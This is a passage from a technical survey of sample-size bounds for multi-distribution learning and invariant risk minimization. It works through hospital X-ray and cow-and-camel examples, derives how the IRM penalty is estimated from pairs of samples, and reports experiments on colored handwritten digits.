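Haghtalab and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order (ln|H| + k ln(min(k, ln|H|)/δ))/ε². The k/ε² part arises when each of the k hospitals has its own kind of X-ray and its diagnoses are decided by its own nearly fair coin. Images from one hospital then give no information about another, so each must supply on the order of 1/ε² images. The total number of samples the game needs seemed to contradict an earlier lower bound by Chen and colleagues, in which ln|H| is multiplied by ln k. Haghtalab and colleagues traced the conflict to a small error in the earlier proof and confirmed the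 error with Chen's group.

These results do not give 20 hospitals a reason to replace the direct remedy with the game. The published algorithm sets T to (36/ε²)(9 ln|H| + 35k ln(k/δ)), which makes 2T about 30.6 million images in the running example, compared with 54,380 for the direct remedy. The constants come from a proof and may be far larger than necessary, so we cannot tell from these two numbers which method would need fewer images in practice. Even without the constants, (ln|H| + k ln(k/δ))/ε² is about 12,700 for the game and k ln|H|/ε² is about 13,800 for the direct remedy, because with only 1,000 models ln|H| is too small for the game to save much.

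With up to 324 hospitals, the game's published guarantee requires at least as many images as the direct remedy, however large H is. With 1,000 hospitals, it requires fewer images once each model takes more than about 27,000 bits to describe.

The idea also helps in training neural networks, where the environments are groups within a dataset. Haghtalab and colleagues tested a version that draws more examples from difficult groups. They compared it with group DRO, a standard method that samples all groups equally and gives more weight to examples from difficult ones. With standard settings, accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, was 60.0% for ERM, 76.9% for group DRO and 86.4% for the new method. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the accuracies were 41.1%, 41.7% and 88.9%. The new method did worse than group DRO in one comparison, on the language dataset MultiNLI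 with training stopped early (43.1% against 77.7%). These experiments resampled fixed datasets, so they tested the training method but not whether it reduces the amount of data needed.

### Infinite classes and the 2023 question

The game needs a finite H because it keeps a weight for every model. An infinite class of VC dimension d can be replaced with a finite cover, but each original model needs a representative in the cover that is close to it at every hospital. Building such a cover takes about d/ε images from each hospital, or dk/ε in total. Alternatively, the engineers can run ERM on the current mixture in every round. This takes about d/ε² new images per round for about 1/ε² rounds, or about d/ε⁴ in total. Awasthi and colleagues therefore asked in 2023 whether a total of order (d + k)/ε², apart from logarithms, is enough, which would match the lower bound.

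Zhang and colleagues proved later that year that it is. Their algorithm also runs ERM on the current mixture in every round, but it reuses all the images from earlier rounds and draws more only when some hospital's weight has at least doubled since the last draw. The number of images from each hospital is roughly proportional to the highest weight that hospital ever had, so the total is about (d + k)/ε² times the sum of these highest weights. This sum could in principle be close to k, if each hospital in turn had nearly all the weight.

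The difficult part of the proof is showing that the sum grows only logarithmically. In each round the algorithm finds a model that does well on the current mixture, which keeps the hospital weights from moving quickly in one direction. A weight needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to rise from 1/8 to 1/4, and the algorithm runs for only about ln(k/δ)/ε² rounds. At most eight hospitals can have a weight of 1/8 or more at once, so few can ever reach 1/4. Smaller weights require a more careful count.

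Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, independently reached nearly the same total, with an extra factor that grows more slowly than any power of k/ε. The number of rounds depends on how much the loss can differ between hospitals. Peng starts with an algorithm that needs (d + k)/ε⁴ examples and runs it at the coarser accuracy √ε, which needs only (d + k)/ε². This finds models that are at most √ε worse than the optimum at any hospital, so the main algorithm works with a narrower range of losses and needs about 1/ε rounds instead of 1/ε². The total falls to (d + k)/ε³. Using the improved algorithm in the same way lowers the exponent of 1/ε to 8/3, and further repetitions bring it close to 2. Peng's algorithm takes exponential time, whereas the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues is fast whenever ERM is.

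Both results describe how the total number of samples grows, but they are useless for planning a study. With k = 20, d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Zhang and colleagues' stated constants give a total of more than a trillion images.

Another practical problem is that these algorithms repeatedly change which environment they sample, while real hospitals would send data in a few batches. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, studied how many rounds of collection are necessary. If one of the models is perfect, the best total with r rounds is roughly d/ε times k to a power proportional to 1/r, so a few rounds remove most of the dependence on k. Without a perfect model, about √k rounds are enough for a total of order (d + k)/ε², again ignoring logarithms.

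### One classifier or a random draw

The game outputs a set of weights over models. For each patient, a hospital draws a model at random according to these weights, so two identical X-rays may receive different diagnoses. The guarantee holds for the average over these draws.

Drawing one model at random from the mixture and keeping it would not be safe. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example with k hospitals and k models, where each model has a risk of 100% at a different hospital and is always right at the others. With k = 20, an equal mixture of the models has a risk of only 5% at every hospital.

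A majority vote would solve this example, since at each hospital 19 of the 20 models are right. In general, though, voting can double the mixture's risk. The vote is wrong about a patient only if models with at least half the weight are wrong, so its risk at any hospital is at most twice the mixture's. If the best worst-environment risk is 15%, we can guarantee only that the vote's risk is at most a little over 30% at every hospital.

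If the hospitals require a single model from H, they lose this reduction in sample size. Engineers who must choose one of 1,000 finished classifiers face the same restriction. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under this restriction, every algorithm needs on the order of dk/ε² examples in the worst case, even if it can choose where to sample. The direct remedy's sample size therefore has the best possible order when ln|H| is proportional to d, as it is for all labelings of d points.

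Learning a deterministic classifier outside H might still take fewer examples, but Larsen and colleagues showed that finding one can take too much computing time. Their proof uses pairs of imaginary hospitals that see the same kinds of X-ray equally often, but one hospital records pneumonia for all of them and the other for none. Any classifier's risks at the two hospitals add up to 1, so the larger risk is at least 1/2. It equals 1/2 only if the classifier reports pneumonia for exactly half of those kinds.

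With many overlapping pairs, the classifier has to split every group of kinds in half at the same time. Moses Charikar and colleagues proved in 2011 that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where a perfect split exists from cases where every split is far from even. Diagnosing each patient by coin toss avoids the problem, because it gives a risk of 1/2 everywhere. The difficulty remains even if the algorithm knows all the distributions and ERM is easy. Larsen and colleagues conclude that no fast algorithm can always find a nearly optimal deterministic classifier that is also fast to use, unless randomized algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP. Whether a slow algorithm could do it with few examples is still open.

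The proof depends on hospitals that label the same image differently. If an image has the same chance of a pneumonia label at every hospital, and there are finitely many possible images, Larsen and colleagues can turn the mixture into one fixed classifier. For each rare image, they draw one model from the mixture and always use its answer for that image. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the errors from these draws largely cancel over many images. Errors on common images might not cancel, so the algorithm treats those images separately. This requires on the order of k/ε² extra examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Real hospitals may label the same image differently, since some take labels from written reports and others from a panel of radiologists.

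### Certifying a classifier when labels are noisy

For one distribution, a sample of order 1/ε was enough even with 10% of diagnoses wrong at random. When the labels are perfect, k hospitals sharing the same h* need only about (d + k)/ε examples, and the single-distribution result gives some reason to hope that this many would also be enough with random errors.

Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet proved in February 2026 that this is false. In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, they assume that at every hospital, for every image, the recorded diagnosis differs from that of h* with a probability below some limit less than 1/2. Each hospital may have its own classifier. With a constant noise level, the necessary and sufficient number of examples is still of order

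d/ε + k · min(1/ε², d/ε),

apart from logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning a classifier, and the second is the cost of checking it at each hospital.

Checking a classifier takes many images when some records are wrong. Suppose a quarter of all records are wrong at random, and a hospital wants to know whether the error rate of a classifier f is close to 25%, the best possible, or at least 25% + ε. The hospital can count the errors of f, but it needs on the order of 1/ε² images to tell these two rates apart. For ε = 0.01, the rates differ by one percentage point, while the error rate of even h* on 100 images has a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so 100 images are too few to detect the difference.

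The hospital can also learn a good classifier of its own from about d/ε images and compare f with it. The two classifiers make the same errors wherever they agree, and these cancel, so the comparison needs only about 1/ε further images. The first d/ε images are needed because h* is unknown and the hospital has to learn a substitute for it. If h* were known, comparing f with it directly would take only about 1/ε images in total.

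No other method does much better than these two. In the hard case, f is either right about every kind of image or wrong about d unknown kinds among d² rare ones. Each rare kind has a probability of 2ε/d, so the d unknown kinds have a total probability of 2ε. On these kinds f disagrees with 75% of the records instead of 25%, which raises its overall error rate by ε. One disagreement on a rare image is weak evidence that f is wrong, because a quarter of the records are wrong. The hospital must either detect the rise in the overall error rate, which takes about 1/ε² images, or see the same rare kinds repeatedly, which takes about d/ε.

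With k hospitals, the hidden errors may be at any one of them, so all k need the test. Learning cannot avoid this requirement. If an algorithm could find good classifiers for all the hospitals from fewer examples, those classifiers could serve as the substitutes for h*, and each hospital could check f with only about 1/ε more images. The test would then use fewer examples than the lower bound allows.

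With d = 1,000, k = 20 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are 100,000 and 200,000, ignoring constants, while (d + k)/ε would be 102,000. If d is below 1/ε, the number of samples needed is of order dk/ε, and the hospitals gain nothing from learning together. As stated, the lower bound applies only when d and 1/ε are both at least 40 million, so it shows how the number of samples needed grows but doesn't give a figure for a real study.

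The algorithm that achieves this rate works in rounds, like that of Blum and colleagues. In each round, it learns a predictor from the pooled data of the remaining hospitals, tests it at each one, and removes the hospitals where it passes. A test needs about (ε + η)/ε² images, where η is now the share of wrong records. This is only about 1/ε when η is as small as ε.

The number of examples needed rises again if each hospital's risk must be within ε of its own lowest possible risk, and these lowest risks are unknown and differ between hospitals. The number is then at least on the order of k√d/ε, even when d is much larger than 1/ε. Hanashiro and colleagues' lower bound still applies if all the hospitals must share a single classifier, but nobody has shown that the same number of examples is enough.

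## 2019 to 2021: adding an invariance constraint, and why the gradient bound enters to the fourth power

Every method so far evaluates a model by its risks at the training hospitals. A model can have a low risk at all of them and still fail at the next one if it relies on something that only happens to accompany the disease. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels on sand, so a network can learn to tell the landscapes apart instead of the animals, and then misclassify a cow on a beach.

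Suppose the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in the first and 90% in the second. Pooling the photographs discards this difference, but Arjovsky and colleagues want to use it, because a link that varies between the training environments may well not hold in a new one.

A small example shows what is at stake. Let cows and camels be equally common, let camels be on sand as often as cows are on grass, and code a cow as 1 and a camel as −1. One model reports 0.7 for grass and −0.7 for sand. Another looks at the animal's shape, which points to the right animal 75% of the time in every country, and reports 0.5 or −0.5. With squared loss, their risks are:

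| | First country | Second country (90%) | New country (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background model | 0.65 | 0.37 | 2.61 |
| Shape model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

ERM on the pooled photographs picks the background model. Minimizing the worst-environment risk also picks it, since 0.65 is less than 0.75. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness conditions, a minimizer of the worst training risk is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. In their examples, no such average leads to the invariant model.

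### From invariant predictors to rescaling

Their definition splits a model into a representation, which turns the input into features, and a final step w, which turns the features into a prediction. The model is an invariant predictor if the same w has the lowest risk in every environment, given those features. For squared loss and cross-entropy, the best w depends only on the average label for each value of the features, so this average must be the same in every environment where the value occurs. The average label of a photograph with grass is 0.6 in the first country and 0.8 in the second, so the background fails this condition. The average label for a cow-like shape is 0.5 in both countries.

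Invariant risk minimization (IRM) chooses the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk over the training environments. Ahuja and colleagues give conditions under which an invariant predictor is also the best choice for new environments. Suppose that, given the right features, the label has the same mean in every environment and always the same variance. A model that predicts this mean then has a risk equal to that variance in every environment. Suppose also that in some possible environment the rest of the input adds no information about the label. No model can have a lower risk there, so no model can have a lower worst-case risk over all environments. In the example, this environment would be a country where both animals are equally often on grass and on sand, and the lowest risk any model can reach there is 0.75.

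Checking the definition directly is slow, because it requires finding the best final step for every environment each time the representation changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the final step with a single number w that multiplies the model's output. Rescaling the model has the same effect as changing w, so they fix w = 1 and require that no other value of w gives a lower risk in any environment. D_i(h) is the derivative of R_i(w·h) with respect to w, at w = 1. For squared loss and cross-entropy, the risk is a convex function of w, so w = 1 minimizes the risk in environment i exactly when D_i(h) = 0.

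For squared loss, D_i(h) is twice the difference between the expected value of h(x)² and that of h(x)y, where x is the input and y the label. The background model has a derivative of 0.14 in the first country, where shrinking its outputs to 0.6 would lower the risk, and −0.14 in the second, where raising them to 0.8 would. The shape model has a derivative of zero in both. The background model's two derivatives cancel on the pooled data, which is why the penalty squares them before averaging:

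J(h) = π_1 D_1(h)² + … + π_k D_k(h)².

Here π_i is the share of the data from environment i. With equal shares, the background model's penalty is 0.0196. In training, Arjovsky and colleagues add a multiple of the squared derivatives to the risk and minimize the sum by gradient descent.

This condition is weaker than the original definition. A model that always outputs 0 satisfies it, since rescaling 0 changes nothing, although its high risk usually rules it out. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives a more troubling example. One yes-or-no signal is right 90% of the time in every environment, and a second is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. A model that outputs about 0.96 when both signals are yes, 0.29 when only the first is, −0.29 when only the second is, and −0.96 when neither is has a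 derivative of exactly zero in both training environments.

Its training risks, with half the squared difference as the loss, are 0.15 and 0.17, both lower than the invariant model's 0.18. In a new environment where the second signal is right only 10% of the time, the invariant model still has a risk of 0.18, but the ERM model has 0.28 and the model that passed the rescaling test has 0.38. Khezeli, Blaas, Soboczenski and colleagues (2021), in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, also point to counterexamples in which the penalty is arbitrarily small although the representation is not invariant. The sample sizes below guarantee a low penalty, which does not always imply invariance.

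### Estimating the penalty from pairs

Requiring a penalty of exactly zero does not work on a finite sample. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM finds the right model and changed the signals' error rates by at most half a percentage point, to imitate sampling error. With the exact constraint, IRM then returned the model that always outputs 0.

Ahuja and colleagues therefore allow a penalty of up to s, the penalty slack. Their version of IRM estimates J(h) for every model in H, keeps the models whose estimate is at most s, and picks the one with the lowest empirical risk. (They write ε for the slack and ν for the accuracy, which is ε here.)

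The hospital can use this penalty only with classifiers that output a number. If a diagnosis depended only on the sign of the output, rescaling the output would not change the diagnosis, so a loss that counts wrong diagnoses would give every model a penalty of zero. Suppose the engineers instead code pneumonia as 1/2 and its absence as −1/2, keep the outputs between these values, and use squared loss. The range B is then still 1.

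We write g for the derivative of the loss on one image with respect to a factor that scales the model's output. The gradient bound, G, is the largest absolute value g can have for any model and image. D_i(h) is the expected value of g for model h at hospital i, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to an average of g. But the penalty contains D_i(h)², and no function of a single image has that expected value for every distribution.

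An obvious estimate is to average g over m images from hospital i and square the result. But the expected square of any quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so this estimate is too high on average:

E[(average of g)²] = D_i(h)² + v/m,

where v is the variance of g. The shape model has v = 0.75. With 100 photographs from each country, its estimated penalty averages 0.0075, although the true penalty is zero and even the background model's is only 0.0196. The bias disappears as m grows, but it is largest for models with variable derivatives and for hospitals with few images.

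Ahuja and colleagues avoid the bias by taking two independent images from the same hospital and multiplying their derivatives, g and g′. Because the images are independent,

E[g g′] = E[g] E[g′] = D_i(h)².

If the hospital is also drawn at random, with probabilities π_i, the expected product is J(h). The n images form n/2 pairs, and the average of their products, Ĵ(h), is an unbiased estimate of J(h) with bounded terms. Unlike J(h), it can be negative. The published code of Arjovsky and colleagues uses the same idea during training, multiplying the average derivative over the even-numbered examples by the average over the odd-numbered ones.

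Both members of each pair must come from the same hospital. If they came from different hospitals, the product of their derivatives would have expected value D_1(h)D_2(h), which is −0.0196 for the background model, and this would hide the disagreement that the penalty is meant to detect.

### The sample size

Each derivative lies between −G and G, so a product lies between −G² and G², an interval of width 2G². In Hoeffding's inequality, 2G² takes the place of B and n/2 takes the place of n. The chance that one model's estimated penalty is off by κ/2 or more is at most

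2 exp(−2(n/2)(κ/2)²/(2G²)²) = 2 exp(−nκ²/(16G⁴)).

This is where the fourth power comes from. Multiplying two derivatives squares G, and Hoeffding's inequality squares the range again.

Half of the failure probability covers the penalties and the other half the risks, each with a union bound over the |H| models. Setting 2|H| exp(−nκ²/(16G⁴)) equal to δ/2 gives the first term of Ahuja and colleagues' Proposition 2, and the usual argument for ERM gives the second:

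n ≥ max(16G⁴/κ², 8L²/ε²) ln(4|H|/δ).

L is again the limit on the absolute value of the loss, and 2B² can replace 8L². With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model then has a penalty of at most s and a risk within ε of the lowest among all models in H whose penalty is at most s.

For the running example, let G = 1, s = 0.1 and κ = 0.05. The penalty requires 6,400 × ln(80,000) ≈ 72,254.6 images, which rounds up to 72,255. The risk requires 2,258, so adding the constraint makes the required sample 32 times as large. If G is 2, the penalty requires 1,156,074 images, while the risk still requires 2,258 unless the range of the loss changes.

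Part of this growth depends on units, as with B and ε. Doubling the loss doubles every derivative and makes every penalty four times as large. If the engineers also multiply s by four, κ becomes four times as large, so G²/κ and the sample size stay the same. The fourth power matters when G grows while the penalties the engineers need to tell apart stay the same.

### The margin κ

The margin κ is the distance from s to the nearest penalty of any model in H. With s = 0.1 and κ = 0.05, every model has a penalty of at most 0.05 or at least 0.15. If every estimate is within κ/2 = 0.025 of the true penalty, a model from the lower group has an estimate of at most 0.075 and passes, while one from the upper group has an estimate of at least 0.125 and fails. The models that pass on the sample are then the same ones that should pass.

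ERM needs nothing like this, because confusing two models with similar risks does little harm. A small error in a penalty can do a lot of harm by changing which models are allowed. If it excludes the best allowed model, the next best may have a much higher risk. If it admits a forbidden model, that model may well be selected, since models like the background model have low training risks. Once the allowed set is correct, the three comparisons used for ERM apply to the models in it.

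The proof bounds the error more tightly than this argument requires. Any error below κ leaves each model on the correct side of s, so κ can replace κ/2 in the inequality. This changes 16G⁴ to 4G⁴ and reduces the number of images needed in the running example from 72,255 to 18,064.

The engineers do not know the margin κ, because it depends on the true penalties of all 1,000 models. If at least one model is allowed, κ cannot exceed s, so a strict limit on the penalty always requires a large sample. In the example with cows, s must be below 0.0196 to exclude the background model, and κ is largest, at 0.0098, when s is halfway between the two models' penalties.

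The formula also depends on |H| indirectly, through κ, which can only shrink or stay the same when a model is added to H. If the penalties of 1,000 models were spread at random between 0 and 1, the nearest one would be about 0.0005 from s on average, and the published formula would require about 720 million images. With twice as many models, κ would be about half as large and the sample more than four times as large. In such a class, n grows with |H|² ln|H| rather than with ln|H|. If the penalties vary continuously, as in most infinite classes, some model usually has a penalty of exactly s, so κ is zero.

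For infinite classes, Ahuja and colleagues give up exact recovery, and doing so also helps with a finite list. The engineers choose a tolerance τ and keep every model whose estimated penalty is at most s + τ. If all estimates are within τ of the truth, they keep every model with a penalty of at most s and none with a penalty above s + 2τ. The chosen model's risk is then at most ε above that of the best model with a penalty of at most s, whatever the margin. For τ = 0.05 this takes 18,064 images, and the chosen model's penalty is at most 0.2 instead of 0.1. Because the engineers choose τ, they can work out the sample size in advance, which they could not do when it depended on the margin.

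### How large G is

For squared loss, the derivative of (w·h(x) − y)² at w = 1 is 2h(x)(h(x) − y). If outputs lie between −M and M and labels between −K and K, then

G = 2M(M + K).

With the hospital's coding, M = K = 1/2 and G = 1. If outputs and labels instead lie between −1 and 1, G = 4, and the published formula requires about 18.5 million images for κ = 0.05.

Ahuja and colleagues keep the factor 2 in one derivation in their supplement but drop it when they bound the derivative, which gives M(M + K). For M = K = 1, this bound gives G = 2 and about 1.16 million images. Because G is half what it should be and enters to the fourth power, that is one sixteenth of the images the theorem requires. Defining the loss as half the squared difference, as Kamath and colleagues do, makes M(M + K) correct but also reduces every penalty to a quarter. The margin shrinks with the penalties, so the theorem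 still requires the larger sample.

The number of images also depends on how the labels are coded. Suppose the engineers code pneumonia as 1 and its absence as 0, and the classifiers report probabilities. The losses are the same as before, but rescaling now multiplies the probability instead of its distance from 1/2, so the penalties measure something different. The derivative 2p(p − y) can be as large as 2, when a classifier reports p = 1 for a healthy patient, but never lower than −1/2. With G = 2 and the same κ, the formula gives 1,156,074 images. Products of two such derivatives lie between −1 and 4, a width of 5 instead of 8, and using the smaller width reduces the number to 451,592.

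With cross-entropy for two classes, w multiplies the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds. If no logit exceeds M in size, G is slightly less than M. A classifier that can report a probability of 99.9% has logits of up to 6.9, so G is also about 6.9. Its fourth power is almost 2,300, which raises the running example to about 164 million images. Limiting the reported probabilities to between 5% and 95% would lower G to about 2.8 and the number of images to about 4.4 million.

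### Drawing the pairs

Ahuja and colleagues assume that the engineers draw n single images, each from a random hospital, and then pair them within hospitals. Their proof treats the n/2 pairs as independent draws from one distribution, in which a random hospital supplies both images. The procedure does not quite match this, because the number of images drawn from each hospital fixes how many pairs it supplies, so the pairs' hospitals are not drawn independently. The variance of a hospital's number of pairs is half what it would be if each pair had its own randomly drawn hospital. A hospital with an odd number of images also leaves one unpaired.

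The simplest fix is to draw a hospital with probabilities π_i, draw two images from it, and repeat this n/2 times. The pairs are then independent and identically distributed, as the proof requires, but the n losses are no longer independent because the two images in a pair share a hospital. For the risk, the engineers can treat each pair's average loss as one observation, which doubles the number of images needed from 2,258 to 4,516. The penalty still requires far more images, so the total does not change.

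The bound also holds for the original procedure, apart from the unpaired images. Let φ_i be the expected value of e^(λ × product) for a pair from hospital i. Hoeffding's proof requires an upper bound on the expected value of e^(λ × sum of the products). For pairs from randomly drawn hospitals, this expected value is (Σ π_i φ_i)^(n/2). For single images paired afterwards, each image contributes a factor √φ_i, which gives (Σ π_i √φ_i)^n. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the second value is at most the first, and the rest of the proof still holds.

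Engineers could also fix the number of images from each hospital in proportion to π_i. The pairs are then independent but not identically distributed, and Hoeffding's inequality still applies.

### Why the number of hospitals does not appear

The formula does not contain k, for the same reason that pooled ERM does not depend on k. The penalty is an average over hospitals, and however many hospitals there are, a pair from a random one is one bounded observation of that average.

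The guarantee for a single hospital is correspondingly weak. With k equally weighted hospitals, a model with a penalty of J can have a squared derivative of kJ at one of them. In the running example, an allowed model can have a penalty of 0.05, so with 20 hospitals its squared derivative could be 1 at one hospital and zero at the other 19. Since G = 1, that is the largest possible value, so the constraint does not rule out the worst possible violation at one hospital.

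To control every hospital, the engineers can require that each D_i(h)² is at most s, with the same margin κ for the largest of the k squares. If they estimate every square from its own pairs, the union bound covers k|H| combinations, and each hospital needs

m ≥ (16G⁴/κ²) ln(4k|H|/δ)

images. For 20 hospitals this is 91,428 each, or about 1.83 million in total, which is 25 times the number for the average penalty.

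Most of this cost comes from the pairs. A product of two derivatives is a very noisy observation of a small square, and it is much cheaper to estimate the derivative first and square it afterwards. This estimate is biased, but the bias does no harm if the derivative itself is accurate enough. Hoeffding's inequality for an average of g, which has a range of 2G, shows that all k|H| derivatives are within t of their true values, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, once

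m ≥ (2G²/t²) ln(4k|H|/δ).

A model that breaks the limit has a derivative of magnitude at least √(s + κ) at one or more hospitals, so t = √(s + κ) − √s is small enough to detect it. The gap on the other side of √s is wider. With s = 0.1 and κ = 0.05, t is about 0.071, and each hospital needs 5,657 images. The total of 113,140 images is only about 1.6 times what the paired estimator needs for the average penalty alone.

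The same estimates also determine which models satisfy the limit on the average penalty. The square root of J(h) is a root-mean-square of the derivatives, so errors of at most t in each derivative change this square root by at most t.

This calculation also shows that the fourth power is not always necessary, because for fixed s and κ the number of images grows with G² instead of G⁴. With G = 2, the 20 hospitals need 452,520 images in total, compared with 1,156,074 for the average penalty by pairs. The difference is much larger when the penalties are small and there are few environments. In the cow example, where H contains two models and G is 2.38, the published formula requires about 27 million photographs to exclude the background model with 95% confidence. If the derivatives are first averaged within each country, the requirement falls to about 78,000.

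### When ERM and IRM need nearly the same sample

IRM can need far fewer samples if all the features are reliable. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs differs between environments, but the expected label for each input does not. For example, one hospital may see older patients than another, while the same image indicates the same risk of pneumonia at both. Ahuja and colleagues also assume that every input can occur in every environment, that the loss is squared error, and that H contains the model m that outputs the expected label for every input.

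This model, m, has the lowest possible risk in every environment. No multiplier can lower its risk further, so its penalty is zero. Both ERM and IRM should therefore choose m, and the constraint only has to avoid excluding it. Wrongly accepting or excluding other models does no harm, because by the usual three comparisons, any model with lower risk than m on the sample has a risk within ε of m's.

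The engineers therefore need an accurate penalty estimate for one model instead of 1,000. This removes |H| from the penalty's logarithm, and the slack s replaces the margin κ. The proof of Proposition 4 gives

n ≥ max((8L²/ε²) ln(4|H|/δ), (16G⁴/s²) ln(4/δ)).

The proposition has ln(2/δ) in the second term, but the proof splits δ in two, which gives ln(4/δ). For large classes the first term is larger, and it differs from the number of samples for ERM only in having a factor of 4 instead of 2 inside the logarithm.

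For a class of 1,000 models with G = 1 and s = 0.1, the second term is 7,012, more than three times the 2,120 images that ERM needs. The first term would equal it only with about 21 trillion models. But here too the proof is stricter than necessary. It requires the estimated penalty of m to be within s/2 of zero, although m passes if its estimate is at most s. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality with t = s gives (4G⁴/s²) ln(2/δ), or 1,476 images. The risk term is then the larger of the two, and IRM needs 2,258 images, compared with 2,120 for ERM.

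## 2020 to 2026: how many environments invariance needs, and what experiments showed

The sample sizes for IRM guarantee a low penalty at the hospitals that supplied the data. More images from the same hospitals cannot show whether the chosen model would also be invariant at a new one. Suppose an X-ray has two features unrelated to the lungs, the brightness of the scan and the size of a marker that technicians place beside the patient. At the first hospital, pneumonia patients average 2 units higher than other patients on brightness and 1 unit higher on marker size. At the second, the differences are 1 and 2. Neither feature has a stable link to the disease, but their sum averages 3 units higher for pneumonia patients at both hospitals.

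If pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals and the features vary equally around their averages, a model that relies on the sum looks invariant. Even unlimited data from these two hospitals would not expose this problem. A third hospital where both differences are 1 would expose it, because the sum is only 2 units higher there. With a single hospital there is nothing to compare, and *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) points out that IRM's original definition then reduces to minimizing the risk.

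### One equation per environment

Ahuja and colleagues analyze the problem for linear models. Each input x is a list of q numbers. A model φ is a list of q weights, and its prediction φ·x is the weighted sum of those numbers. The label equals φ*·x plus noise, and the goal is to find φ*, which relies only on the features that cause the label. The noise is independent of those features but may be correlated with the others, which creates spurious links.

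Let C_i be the matrix of expected products of every two features at hospital i, r_i the list of expected products of each feature with the noise, and u = φ − φ* the error in the weights. With squared loss, the derivative in IRM's penalty is

D_i(φ) = 2φ · (C_i u − r_i).

Each hospital therefore gives one equation, D_i(φ) = 0. The right model φ* satisfies all of them, and IRM can exclude a spurious model only if it fails at least one. A wrong model satisfies every equation only if φ is at right angles to all the vectors v_1, …, v_k, where v_i = C_i u − r_i. If these vectors span all q dimensions, the only such φ is zero.

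Arjovsky and colleagues' "linear general position" condition requires the vectors to span all q dimensions for every nonzero u. When the representation is a single number, as it is here, the condition also requires more than 2q − 1 environments. The k vectors fail to span q dimensions only if k − q + 1 independent coincidences happen together, and choosing the q numbers in u suitably can produce q of them. Ruling out this failure for every u therefore requires k − q + 1 > q, which is the same as k > 2q − 1.

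With 10 features, the engineers need at least 20 hospitals, and with 1,000 features, at least 2,000. The hospitals must also differ enough, because two hospitals with the same C_i and r_i give the same equation.

### From a small penalty to the right model

On a finite sample the engineers can only establish that the penalty is small, so they need to know how far a model with a small penalty can be from φ*. Proposition 5 of Ahuja and colleagues answers this. Let π_min be the smallest share of the data that any hospital supplies, and suppose the penalty J(φ) is at most s. Then

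s ≥ 4 Σ π_i (φ·v_i)² ≥ 4π_min Σ (φ·v_i)² ≥ 4π_min λ|φ|².

Here |φ| is the length of φ, and λ is the smallest value of Σ (w·v_i)² over all vectors w of length 1. So λ measures how well the vectors v_i cover the direction they cover worst.

The proof assumes that every candidate has |φ|² > ω for some positive ω, which excludes the model that always outputs 0. It also assumes that λ is at least 1/(4π_min ω) whenever |u|² ≥ s, which is a stronger form of general position. If a model with a penalty of at most s had |u|² ≥ s, the chain of inequalities would give |φ|² ≤ ωs. This contradicts |φ|² > ω because s is below 1, so every such model has weights within √s of φ*.

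To use this with data, the engineers keep the models whose estimated penalty is at most s/2. If every estimate is within s/2 of the truth, all the models they keep have a penalty of at most s. The paired estimator achieves this once

n ≥ (16G⁴/s²) ln(2|H|/δ),

which is 16,955 images for 1,000 models with G = 1, s = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The formula contains neither the margin κ nor the accuracy ε, because every model that passes is close to φ* and it hardly matters which of them the engineers pick. ERM has no such guarantee. Ahuja and colleagues prove that in these settings it goes on using the spurious features even with unlimited data.

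The assumption about λ is demanding, however, because all the vectors r_i are at right angles to φ*. When φ is close to φ*, each v_i is close to −r_i and so has only a small component along φ*. For any fixed set of hospitals, the assumption therefore fails once s is small enough, and the proof no longer gives an explicit distance.

According to the paper's errata, Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found an error in an earlier proof of Proposition 5. The authors corrected it and report that their main findings did not change. The condition on λ in the main text still omits ω, and in that form the argument works only if s is no larger than ω.

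Proposition 6 extends the result to labels that depend on products of up to p features. Ahuja and colleagues treat every such product as a new feature, so q features become q + q² + … + q^p, and the number of environments must grow in proportion to q^p. For q = 10 and p = 2, there are 10 + 100 = 110 features, and the condition requires at least 220 environments, compared with 20 in the linear case. The 110 features include both x₁x₂ and x₂x₁, and with such duplicates the vectors can never span all 110 dimensions. Without the duplicates, 65 features remain and 130 environments can be enough.

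### Colored digits

Ahuja and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten digits in two colors, a task that Arjovsky and colleagues had introduced. The label indicates whether the digit is 5 or higher. In the "anti-causal" version, 25% of the labels are flipped at random, and color is then assigned to match the resulting label in 90% of the images in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. A model that uses only the digit has a 25% error rate in every environment, while one that uses only the color has a 15% error rate in training, if the two training environments are of equal size, and 90% in the test environment.

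In the "confounded" version, the color indicates whether the label was flipped, so a network can use the color to correct its reading of the digit. Using the color again helps in training and hurts in the test. In the covariate-shift version, the labels are never flipped, and the color matches them more often only because of how the researchers selected the images. The digit alone determines the label in all three environments.

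The researchers trained the same kind of network with ERM and IRM on 1,000 to 60,000 images, with ten trials for each size. The table gives the average test error in percent.

| Training images | Anti-causal: ERM | Anti-causal: IRM | Confounded: ERM | Confounded: IRM | Covariate shift: ERM | Covariate shift: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 65.2 | 65.6 | 47.3 | 42.8 |
| 10,000 | 74.7 | 60.4 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 15.8 | 14.8 |
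| 30,000 | 69.9 | 49.6 | 67.3 | 47.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| 60,000 | 72.0 | 32.8 | 67.6 | 44.9 | 8.2 | 9.6 |

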